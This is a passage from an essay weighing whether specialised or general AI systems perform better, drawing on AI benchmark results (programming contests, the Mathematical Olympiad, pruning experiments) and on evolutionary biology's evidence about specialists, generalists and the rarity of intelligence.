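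Goldfeder and colleagues find further support in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of the input to only a few blocks of parameters, called experts. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting this model for programming contests. Goldfeder and colleagues take such routing as evidence that sharing every parameter across every input doesn't work well. However, the router and experts form a single system that covers a wide range of tasks, so routing is also some evidence that a general system can keep its skills from interfering with each other if it has enough memory.

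Their own prediction about folding both proteins and laundry makes an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization" through routing or separate modules. With that exception, the premise limits how engineers can organise a general system but no longer implies that the system must perform worse.

They also argue that planning is intractable in the worst case, so an agent that has to plan in arbitrary environments needs a lot of computation. A specialist avoids the worst cases by handling only environments whose structure it can exploit. But a general system can exploit structure too, if it recognises the kind of problem it faces. For example, a person who can play chess and plan a train journey uses a different method for each.

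### When breadth has to cost something

A weak version of the premise is certainly true. If a team ranks every design it could build by how well each one folds proteins, the best design does at least as well as any general design, because the ranking includes the general designs. But the best design might itself be general. Claim B depends on the stronger premise that the best design is never, or hardly ever, general.

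A simple model shows when the stronger statement holds. Suppose a specialist puts all its effort into one task, while a generalist divides its effort equally among n tasks. The generalist's effective effort on the specialist's task is

e = B × (1/n + s × (n − 1)/n).

- B is the generalist's total budget, as a multiple of the specialist's.
- s is the transfer: how much a unit of effort on another task helps with this one, compared with a unit spent on this task directly.
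- e is measured so that the specialist's effort is 1.

Suppose also that the specialist makes errors 8 per cent of the time, and that the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in effective effort. The results for ten tasks are below. The numbers are invented and serve only to illustrate the pattern.

| Transfer (s) | Generalist's errors with an equal budget | Budget it needs to match the specialist |
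|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 19.2% | 18.2 times as much |
| 0 | 16% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 9.6% | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 8% | the same |
| 2 | 6.6% | about half as much |

A specialist must outperform a generalist at the specialist's task if their budgets are equal and the tasks share nothing. If money spent on other tasks also improves performance on that task, but by less than money spent on it directly, the specialist still wins with an equal budget. However, a generalist with somewhat more money can then overtake it. The generalist may well get that money, since a developer can spread the cost of a general model over many uses.

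A transfer above 1 would mean that practising other tasks helps more than practising the task itself. This can happen when data for the task has run out and further practice repeats the same examples, or when the task is too hard to learn directly.

### A narrow skill that needed broader training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed a task of the second kind. Each input is a string of 68 bits. The first four are switches, and each switch has its own set of four bits among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones in that switch's set is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for the 16 bits in the four sets combined. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which switch.

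The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, typically needing no more than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, although every example was of that task, compared with one in five for the first group.

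Odd-or-even questions are hard because a single bit can reverse the answer, so a network that uses 15 of the 16 bits correctly still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four simple tasks can solve the combined one by checking whether an odd number of its four answers are "odd". Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network finds the four answers and the second combines them. In line with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) succeeded, and they learned much more slowly.

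This shows that training only on the target task can be a bad way to learn it. But the researchers stress that their task is contrived and that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The extra tasks were also all components of the target task, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a protein model would benefit from training on legal texts.

### The bitter lesson

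A common argument for general systems comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge of a field. In his account, researchers repeatedly build what they know into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation, which most researchers ignore because it changes little during a single project.

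"The Bitter Lesson" includes chess among its examples. Many researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 using massive search. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers stopped looking for edges and cylinders and turned to neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions.

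Goldfeder and colleagues accept all this but deny that it counts against specialisation, because they distinguish knowing about a domain from concentrating on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but Goldfeder and colleagues expect that system still to benefit from working only on proteins.

They are right about what Sutton showed. The winning methods he described were general, but the systems that used them were often narrow, as Deep Blue was. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but with a separately trained network for each game.

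Even so, the lesson implies that some specialists are at a disadvantage. If systems improve by using more computation and data, those in a field with little data of its own will stop improving early, and training on broad data may be the only way to improve them further. Any specialist whose advantage comes from hand-built procedures may also lose that advantage. OpenAI compared such a system with a more general successor.

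### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers three systems. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. OpenAI trained it further on programming and gave it a strategy designed by people. The strategy was to split each problem into its scored parts, generate 10,000 programs for each part, group programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and rank the groups to choose what to submit. The third, o3, was a later general model without this strategy.

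On the contest site CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi competed under the contestants' rules, with 50 submissions per problem, and scored 213 points. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. Specialising o1 clearly improved its results, but o3 then reached 2724 on CodeForces and 395.64 points on the same IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

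Some of the hand-built strategy reappeared in o3 without anyone programming it. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI still helped a little by generating 1,024 solutions per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most computation.

The comparison shows that a specialist's lead can disappear when the next general model is released. A team that specialises a model has to repeat the work on each new one, or hope that it's no longer necessary. The comparison doesn't show that generality is better with equal resources, because o3 also had much more training.

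Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA made a more recent comparison. They trained contest versions, marked CC, of two general models, Nemotron 3 Nano and the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both learned from solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers then ran their own tests on these models and other general models. The scores below are percentages for single attempts. ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of hard programming problems.

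| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | General | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | Specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | General | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | Specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Specialising improved both base models on every test. It brought Nano, with 30 billion parameters, about level with a general model 18 times its size. Ultra gained much less, probably because it was already good at these problems. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, beat both specialists on all three tests. Its lead might come from having more resources, so this doesn't refute the premise for equal budgets.

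Because the tests covered only programming, they can't show whether the specialised models became worse at anything else. These models may have kept most of their original breadth, so it isn't clear that they are narrow systems in the sense used here.

For the 2026 IOI, the team trained another version of Ultra-CC on solutions written by GLM-5.2. Its score on single attempts at the 2025 problems was 59.4 per cent, higher than the earlier version's but still below GLM-5.2's. The team then compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its score to 52.8 per cent but let it make many more attempts in the time allowed. The system generated up to 1,800 programs per problem in five rounds, and used the scores of its earlier submissions to guide later rounds.

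This weaker but faster model scored 535.4 out of 600 during the 2026 contest, ahead of the best human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and used up to 760 NVIDIA processors. Afterwards the team ran its standard procedure five times without the contest-specific changes to the last round, averaging 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The changes may have helped a little, but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. The paper reports no 2026 score for GLM-5.2 with the same procedure, so it is unclear whether a specialist was needed.

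A general model can do well with such a procedure too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA team used gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. The specialisation was in the software around the model rather than in the model's parameters.

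### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* introduced two specialised systems that the company entered in 2024. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems then took two to three days.

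A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points in the contest's 4.5 hours, working from the ordinary text of the problems, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google had given that version extra training on mathematical problem-solving, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems. So although people often cite the result as a win for general systems, it is more fairly described as a partly specialised general model overtaking two systems that could only do mathematics. The seven-point gap is only a rough guide because the problems differed between the two years.

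In 2026, the International Mathematical Olympiad became too easy to separate the best AI systems. The technology companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said the official graders gave their systems full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to a system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. He reported 42 out of 42 for all four. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, rather than the organisers, marked his test. If the marks are right, being general no longer prevents a system from solving problems at this level, but a tie at the maximum score can't show which kind of system is better at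 mathematics.

NVIDIA's entry that year combined general and specialised models. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used the general Nemotron 3 Ultra together with two versions further trained on proofs. All three proposed proofs, and the two specialists checked them and wrote criticisms for the next round. Official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold threshold. In earlier experiments, the team found that adding a second version of the model solved problems that the first couldn't, while doubling the first version's attempts added little. Specialists and generalists can therefore solve more problems together than either can alone, because they fail on different ones.

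The same run shows that formal specialists still have an advantage in checking proofs. The system's own checkers overestimated its score, at about 32 points, because they gave too much credit to two proofs that each earned one point from the official graders. A separate group of AI judges made the same mistake. AlphaProof's formal proofs don't depend on this kind of judgement, because a computer checks every step.

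A general model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the 2026 problems. Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in Anthropic's ordinary coding software, which isn't designed for olympiads. GLM-5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's coding software and 32.0 in a different harness. Other AI models audited the proofs, and a panel of three past medallists reviewed the audits, so these scores aren't directly comparable with official ones. Still, the 11.3-point gain from changing the harness is larger than many of the gaps that people attribute to specialisation, so comparisons can be misleading when the harnesses differ.

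### Proteins and chess

Contest problems are written in words and code, which general models train on in huge quantities. The case for specialists is stronger for tasks that look very different from that training data. Goldfeder and colleagues rely mainly on the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Its developers chose both the training and the network's design for this one task, and it set a new standard of accuracy in 2021.

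AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can do, but it doesn't test the premise. For that, someone would have to train a general system with at least as much protein data and computing power and find that it did worse. Goldfeder and colleagues report no such experiment. They infer the result from negative transfer and the no free lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't support it. The inference from negative transfer is plausible, since training on most other tasks seems unlikely to help with protein folding, but AlphaFold's success doesn't show how large the loss would be.

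Chess is a clearer case. An engine such as Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, far more than a program that reasons in words can. The rules are short and never change, and a program can produce all the practice data it needs by playing itself. Very little of what makes a model good at law or translation would help an engine search faster.

General models may be able to get around this weakness by building their own specialists. If strong chess programs are as easy to write as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, a general model that can write software could probably write one and use it to play.

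### Cutting a narrow system out of a general one

One way to make a specialist is to start with a general model and remove what a task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network, such as individual neurons. They trained networks on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, then measured how much deleting each neuron affected a task in the first family. They deleted the least important neurons first and briefly retrained the rest.

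The skills were often entangled. Even when the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the skill they wanted, they could often recover some of the skill they were trying to remove. How often this happened depended on the network's random starting values. Ordinary training does not encourage a network to keep each skill in its own neurons.

The researchers had more success when they first trained the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The result is encouraging, but it comes from small networks on an artificial task and doesn't show the method would work in a large language model.

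Pruning was also an efficient way to make small networks. The researchers compared it with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. The task was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. For the same amount of data, pruning gave smaller networks than the other two methods, and only aggressive pruning consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

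They found much the same when they turned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, into a model for the programming language Python. For a given size and amount of new data, pruning followed by further training beat both alternatives. The comparison doesn't count the original training of the general model, so it applies only to people who already have one. Developers can now download several for free, so it is reasonable to assume they have one.

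After some further training, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method didn't find a separate set of Python neurons to keep. The researchers used a simple pruning method and didn't test what else the smaller digit and Python models could still do, so these models may not be narrow.

Michaud and colleagues connect this with an open question about what a general model has learned. If its breadth comes from many separate skills, it should in principle be possible to copy one into a small system. If its skills all depend on a single general algorithm, a specialist would need that algorithm too, and might not be much smaller. The entangled networks are consistent with either possibility, because separate skills can be spread over the same neurons.

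### Conditions that favour each kind of system

Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of folding proteins and folding laundry, which are about as unrelated as two tasks can be. The first means predicting the positions of atoms from a sequence of amino acids, and the second means turning camera images into movements of cloth. Transfer between them is probably close to zero, so a specialist should win unless the generalist has a much larger budget. But many tasks that people pay for, such as drafting a contract, summarising a medical record and fixing a program, share the need to read instructions, follow an argument and notice mistakes. The example suits the premise but is a poor guide to work of this kind.

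A specialist is most likely to outperform a generalist when its goal is fixed and easy to measure and it has plenty of data for its task. Engineers can then shape the whole design around that goal, and the specialist gains little from data on other tasks. Limits on size or speed also favour specialists, because a small device may not have room for a model that also handles unrelated tasks. Nano-CC shows how much a small model can gain from concentrating on one field.

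A generalist has the advantage when the task keeps changing, draws on many skills, or has few examples to learn from. A hospital might have only a few hundred records of a rare disease. A system trained only on those records would learn little, while one already trained on other medical data could make better use of each record. The hospital might still adapt a general model to the disease, which would produce a specialised system built from a general one.

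The premise also becomes harder to apply when one system can use another. A general model with access to Stockfish can play chess as well as Stockfish if it passes on the moves correctly. Whether the general system matches the specialist or is still the weaker player depends on whether the engine counts as part of it or as a separate tool, although the person asking for a move gets the same one in both cases.

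## Specialists and generalists in evolution

Evolution has been producing new designs for almost four billion years, far longer than engineers have. Its results seem to support the claims that general intelligence is rare and that specialists usually win. Only one living species builds telescopes and writes software, and most plant-eating insects live on a narrow range of plants.

### One species among millions

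Natural selection has acted on millions of lineages, in nearly every habitat on Earth, but only one has evolved human-level intelligence. According to the argument from rarity, such intelligence is so useful that any lineage able to evolve it would have benefited, and it must therefore fill a very small part of the design space or be very hard to reach.

The number of species is relevant mainly to the second of these conclusions, because every species descends from an earlier one, and so evolution samples only designs close to those that already worked.

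The premise about usefulness is also doubtful. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. A more intelligent tapeworm would need energy for the extra brain tissue and would leave no more offspring than its neighbours.

The count of one also depends on where the threshold is set. Our species is about 300,000 years old but has had writing for only about 5,000 years, so for more than 98 per cent of its history it would have failed any test that required written science. People 50,000 years ago presumably had brains much like ours but lacked the accumulated work of earlier generations, so such a test measures history as well as design. If the threshold is the ability to learn a wide range of tasks, more species may pass it.

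### Why specialists evolve

In 1988, Futuyma and Moreno reviewed biologists' theory of why narrow designs succeed, and Forister, Dyer and colleagues returned to it in *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* (2012). The traditional explanation is that adapting to one resource makes an organism less suited to others. Suppose an insect species can live on two plants, and a gene variant that helps it on one plant harms it on the other. If one plant is much more common, selection will favour the variants that suit that plant, and the species will become a specialist. A generalist carries some variants for each plant, so it never has the best set for either.

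A changing environment can reverse the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each specialist leaves 2 offspring in a cold year and 0.5 in a warm one, while each generalist leaves 1.2 in either. If every year is cold, the specialists multiply 1,024-fold in ten years and the generalists only about sixfold. If cold and warm years alternate, the specialists halve in every warm year and end the decade at their original number, while the generalists still grow about sixfold.

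Variation between places has a different effect. If half of each generation always lands in a cold place and half in a warm one, the specialists average 1.25 offspring and beat the generalists again, because they are never all in a bad place at once.

*Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations of Drosophila* describes a three-year test with 20 populations of fruit flies. Variation in temperature over time produced a kind of generalist, but variation between places did not. Constant temperatures did not produce the specialists the researchers had predicted.

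In this literature, an organism is a specialist or generalist only with respect to a particular resource or condition. Forister and colleagues describe an imaginary insect that eats one plant but tolerates a wide range of climates. Being an ecological generalist does not make an organism a general system in the sense used here. A yeast that can digest twelve sugars, for example, can't learn anything. The ecological evidence is relevant to claim B's assumption that breadth lowers performance, but we can learn almost nothing about intelligence from it.

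### Measured costs of breadth

The standard test of the theory is to raise siblings on different plants. If adapting to one plant reduces performance on another, families that do well on the first should do badly on the second. Forister and colleagues report that the correlations between performance on different plants are nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero. Some families are more vigorous and do better on every plant.

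Goldfeder and colleagues apply the ecological argument to AI, citing the 2012 review for the claim that a generalist never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. They overlook that the review presents this claim as the traditional model and then reports that researchers have found little support for it.

Most of the experiments with negative results had little statistical power, and most measured only young insects, so they could have missed a trade-off that appears in adults. A few genes with strong trade-offs could also keep a generalist from perfection while differences in vigour hide their effects.

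*Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (Opulente, LaBella and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It analysed the genomes of 1,154 yeast strains from nearly every known species of one ancient group, and measured how fast 853 of them grew on 18 sources of carbon, mostly sugars. The median specialist could use 4 of the sources and the median generalist 12. About 33 per cent of the generalists' growth rates were in the top quarter for the source being tested, compared with 15 per cent of the specialists'. When each yeast was compared only on the source where it grew best, the figures were 43 per cent for generalists and 9 per cent for specialists. No specialist was the fastest yeast on any source.

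Chris Todd Hittinger, who co-led the study, told UW–Madison that the result "really, really surprised us". The yeasts suggest that specialists can also arise by losing abilities without gaining anything in return. The specialists had repeatedly lost genes and abilities that generalists kept, and each additional carbon source a yeast could use went with about 36 more genes. A lineage that never meets a certain sugar, for example, may lose the ability to digest it. However, the researchers measured growth in a laboratory, and specialists may do better at something else, such as surviving in their own habitat.

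Trade-offs do appear under strong selection. *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* reports an experiment in which microbes evolved on fructose, galactose or a mixture of the two. Early improvement on galactose sometimes did not reduce growth on fructose, but further improvement always did. No generalist evolved on the mixture.

These results are consistent with each other if trade-offs arise only near the limit of what a design can do. An organism can improve at two tasks at once while it is well below that limit, but not once it has reached it. The same may be true of AI systems. If so, a general model could keep overtaking specialists as long as neither is close to the limit.

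### A slower search

Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020) suggest in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* that generalists adapt more slowly than specialists, which may explain why they haven't taken over even though breadth often brings so little disadvantage. Suppose a mutation helps a parasite on one host and makes no difference on the others. Selection acts on the mutation at full strength in a specialist on that host, but only about a tenth as strongly in a generalist that does a tenth of its reproducing there. The specialist can therefore keep pace with a host that is evolving defences while the generalist falls behind.

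Bono and colleagues draw some of their evidence from a virus that infects bacteria. Many of the mutations that let it infect a new host made it worse on its usual one, but some did not, and a few improved it. In later experiments, specialists adapted to a new host through a wider variety of mutations than generalists did, and improved faster on the usual host. The researchers say that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. If it is right, specialists can win even where the best possible generalist would match them, because they reach a good design sooner.

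Forister and colleagues review a hypothesis that an insect's small nervous system can attend to only a limited number of cues, so insects that specialise on one plant choose better places to lay eggs and decide faster whether to accept a plant. Of the ecological evidence, this is the most closely related to minds. The hypothesis predicts that specialists have the largest advantage where brains are smallest.

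Specialist species outnumber generalist ones. Stireman (2005), in *The evolution of generalization?*, notes that most species of plant-eating insect use few host plants. But counting species favours specialists, because dozens of specialised fly species can divide up a vine that a single generalist species might otherwise occupy. Comparing total weight can give the opposite result. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that humans, a single species, outweigh all wild mammals by more than eight to one.

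Specialists can sometimes evolve back into generalists. Nosil (2002), in *Transition Rates Between Specialization and Generalization in Phytophagous Insects*, found a tendency towards specialisation but concluded that it was not always a dead end. Forister and colleagues report that most studies find changes in both directions.

### General ability in animals

General intelligence looks harder to evolve than a broad diet. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call its existence a major evolutionary puzzle. Where a problem recurs for thousands of generations, selection can produce a module, an inherited mechanism that solves that problem reliably. Some birds, for example, remember very well where they stored food but have no comparable ability in anything else. General learning takes more brain tissue and more time, and an animal may learn the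 wrong thing. Burkart and colleagues expect general learning to evolve where conditions are unpredictable, much as variation over time favoured generalist fruit flies.

Behaviour that looks intelligent often comes from a specialised module. A digger wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to begin the whole sequence again. To find out whether animals also have a more general ability, researchers test many individuals on varied tasks and look for a common factor like the one in human test scores.

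In 2003, Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, which ranged from finding a platform in water to avoiding a shock. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor explained 38 per cent of the variance. Results for apes are less consistent. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single factor in either group. The chimpanzees' scores separated into one factor for spatial tasks and another for the other tasks.

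Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared species instead of individuals. For 62 primate species, they counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food, and corrected for how much each species had been studied. The five counts were correlated across species, and species that scored highly also had larger brains and did better in laboratory learning tests. The researchers concluded that high general intelligence had evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

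Burkart and colleagues judged the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, though they wanted further tests, especially in primates. Their critics objected to inferring a mental ability from correlations. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction that provides no information about how cognition works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state a similar objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. A healthy mouse may do better than a sick one at every task, just as vigorous insects do better on every plant. Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others develop.

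The criticism weakens the case for a single general mechanism, but it casts much less doubt on the observation that some animals can learn many different things, which is all that generality requires here.

### Similar abilities in distant relatives

If general ability had evolved only in the lineage leading to humans, it might be a fluke. Primates are close relatives, so four origins among them may all depend on a trait their common ancestor already had. Birds are a better test, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g (2017)* argues that Burkart and colleagues relied too heavily on mammals and overlooked substantial evidence from birds.

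Emery and Clayton argued in 2004 that corvids (crows, jays and their relatives) and apes independently evolved similar abilities, including flexible problem-solving and planning. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. Western scrub jays that have stolen food from others move their own food to new hiding places if another bird watched them hide it. Corvids do this without the layered cortex that mammals have, so at least two arrangements of neurons can support such behaviour.

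Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Octopuses can learn to open jars, and in 2009 Finn, Tregenza and Norman described wild octopuses in Indonesia that carried coconut shells across the seabed and later assembled them into shelters. Most octopuses live alone for a year or two and die without raising their young. This fits poorly with the explanation Burkart and colleagues prefer, in which learning from others is central, but they proposed it for vertebrates.

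So flexible learning and problem-solving do not seem to be a fluke. That conclusion does not extend to the ability to build a science, because no crow, octopus or non-human ape has come close to doing so.

### Tooby's bundle of programs

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, denied that even human intelligence has a general core. The law in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He describes the mind as a bundle of "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own area, such as reading faces or predicting how objects move, and useless outside it. In his view, intelligence grows when evolution adds more of them, so there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to find.

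Besides the programs themselves, the bundle needs a way to determine which program should act on which problem and to translate between programs that store information in different forms. When two programs conflict, one has to give way. For example, Tooby once got stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his fear of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

By his own account, though, bundling widens the range of competence and shrinks the range of incompetence. A large enough bundle would be a general system as defined here, because the definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside. People also acquire skills that no inherited program covers. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading module to have evolved, yet a practised reader can't look at a word without reading it. Burkart and colleagues call skills like this secondary modules. Animals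 build them by learning, after which they run as automatically as inherited ones. In their view, vertebrate minds mix both kinds in proportions that differ between species.

Tooby's view matters more for claim A. If a general design needs hundreds of separate programs and the machinery to coordinate them, its description would be long, so general designs would be rare even when simpler designs get more weight. But learning may supply most of the specialised skills, and nobody knows how much of the human mind evolution had to specify in advance.

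### What one case can show

People have used human evolution to argue for both optimism and pessimism about AI. Optimists reason that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this reasoning ignores an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved belongs to a species in which it did, however unlikely that was.

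Suppose there are a trillion planets like the early Earth. On the easy hypothesis, intelligent life evolves on half of them. On the hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in a billion, which is still a thousand planets. Either way, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet. So we seem unable to infer which hypothesis is true from the fact that it evolved on ours.

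Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all the observers who exist, and our existence then favours neither hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If each inhabited planet has the same number of observers, this multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis over the hard one by 500 million. Critics think it absurd to gain so much confidence just from existing. Shulman and Bostrom found that the selection effect weakens the optimists' argument moderately or not at all, depending on which assumption is right.

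Evidence from convergent evolution avoids much of the problem. Crows and octopuses are not our ancestors, so we would be here to ask the question even if they had never become clever. Their abilities show that evolving flexible learning from a simple nervous system is not astronomically improbable, at least on a planet like ours. The objection still applies to the earlier evolution of that nervous system, because we share that ancestry with crows and octopuses.

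A similar effect undermines the argument from rarity. The first species on a planet to develop science will find no other that has, even if a second would have followed 50 million years later. That is a short time in evolution, and the first species may well take over the habitats in which the second would have evolved.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to get information from the timing. Suppose that human evolution had to pass through n hard steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than the planet remains habitable. If step i has a small chance λᵢ of happening in any given year, the chance of completing all n steps within T years is about

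λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

On most planets the sequence never finishes. On the few where it does, the n steps are spread through the available time T like random points on a line, so the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one are both T/(n + 1). The gaps don't depend on which steps were harder.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and by a common estimate the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years. That makes T about 5.5 billion years, with one billion remaining, which suggests four or five hard steps. A single gap is very weak evidence for the number of hard steps, since individual gaps vary widely around the average.

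The model also gives some reason to think that the move from apes to humans was not a hard step. Apes appeared about 25 million years ago. With five hard steps, the chance of a gap that short is only about 2 per cent. If the model is right, the hard steps probably came earlier, perhaps with the origin of life or of complex cells, and had little to do with general intelligence.

Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that humans arrived late because the Earth could not support them sooner. Animals like us, for instance, need an oxygen-rich atmosphere, which took billions of years to form. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may not have been improbable, since rival versions could have died out without trace, or the first version could have occupied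 the niche and kept others from evolving.

Their account explains the late arrival as well as Carter's does without assuming improbable events, but it doesn't rule them out. Evidence of oxygen or life on other planets could help decide between the two accounts, but Earth's history alone probably can't.

### Rare in evolution, rare in engineering

Human-level intelligence may not be hard to build, even if it is extremely hard to evolve. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce, so evolution can't pass through a long series of useless prototypes. Engineers can, and they can also combine parts from unrelated designs. No animal has wheels on an axle, probably because a partly evolved wheel would be useless and a spinning wheel of living tissue would be hard to supply with blood, yet carts are among the simpler machines people make. Although Tooby had doubts about a master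 algorithm, he thought that evolution had covered only a tiny subset of possible programs and that people would build very strange new ones.

Two of the drawbacks that make general intelligence a puzzle for Burkart and colleagues are also less serious for machines. A young ape has to find enough food to fuel its brain, whereas a company can buy electricity. The ape must also learn each skill for itself and may die before the skill becomes useful, while a developer can train a model once and copy it any number of times.

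Traits that are common in nature can also be hard to engineer. Thousands of species run over rough ground, heal their own wounds and build new copies of themselves from food, but no robot does all of this. The number of times a trait has evolved is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, whether that number is high or low.

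## Which designs evolution and training reach, and how

The share of designs that are general says little about how often a particular process, such as evolution or training, will find one.

### A small target that most searches hit

Imagine a landscape divided into a million equal plots. One plot is a pond at the bottom of a wide valley, and 900,000 of the others slope down to it. If balls land on random plots and roll downhill until they stop, 90 per cent end up in the pond, although it covers only a millionth of the area. None stay on the slopes, which cover 90 per cent of the area.

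A region's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a search ends in that region. When searches start at random, the chance of reaching a region depends on the size of its basin and hardly at all on the size of the region itself. When searches all start in one corner of the space, only the paths from that corner matter. Evolution is closer to the second case, while neural network training usually starts from random parameters.

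The number of attempts matters too. If each search has a one in a thousand chance of finding a general design, a thousand independent searches have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the pond, it would take a million blind draws to reach the same chance.

The slopes of a real landscape do not necessarily lead towards general designs. Neural networks are the best place to check this, because researchers can run the same search thousands of times.

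### Why simple functions take up more room

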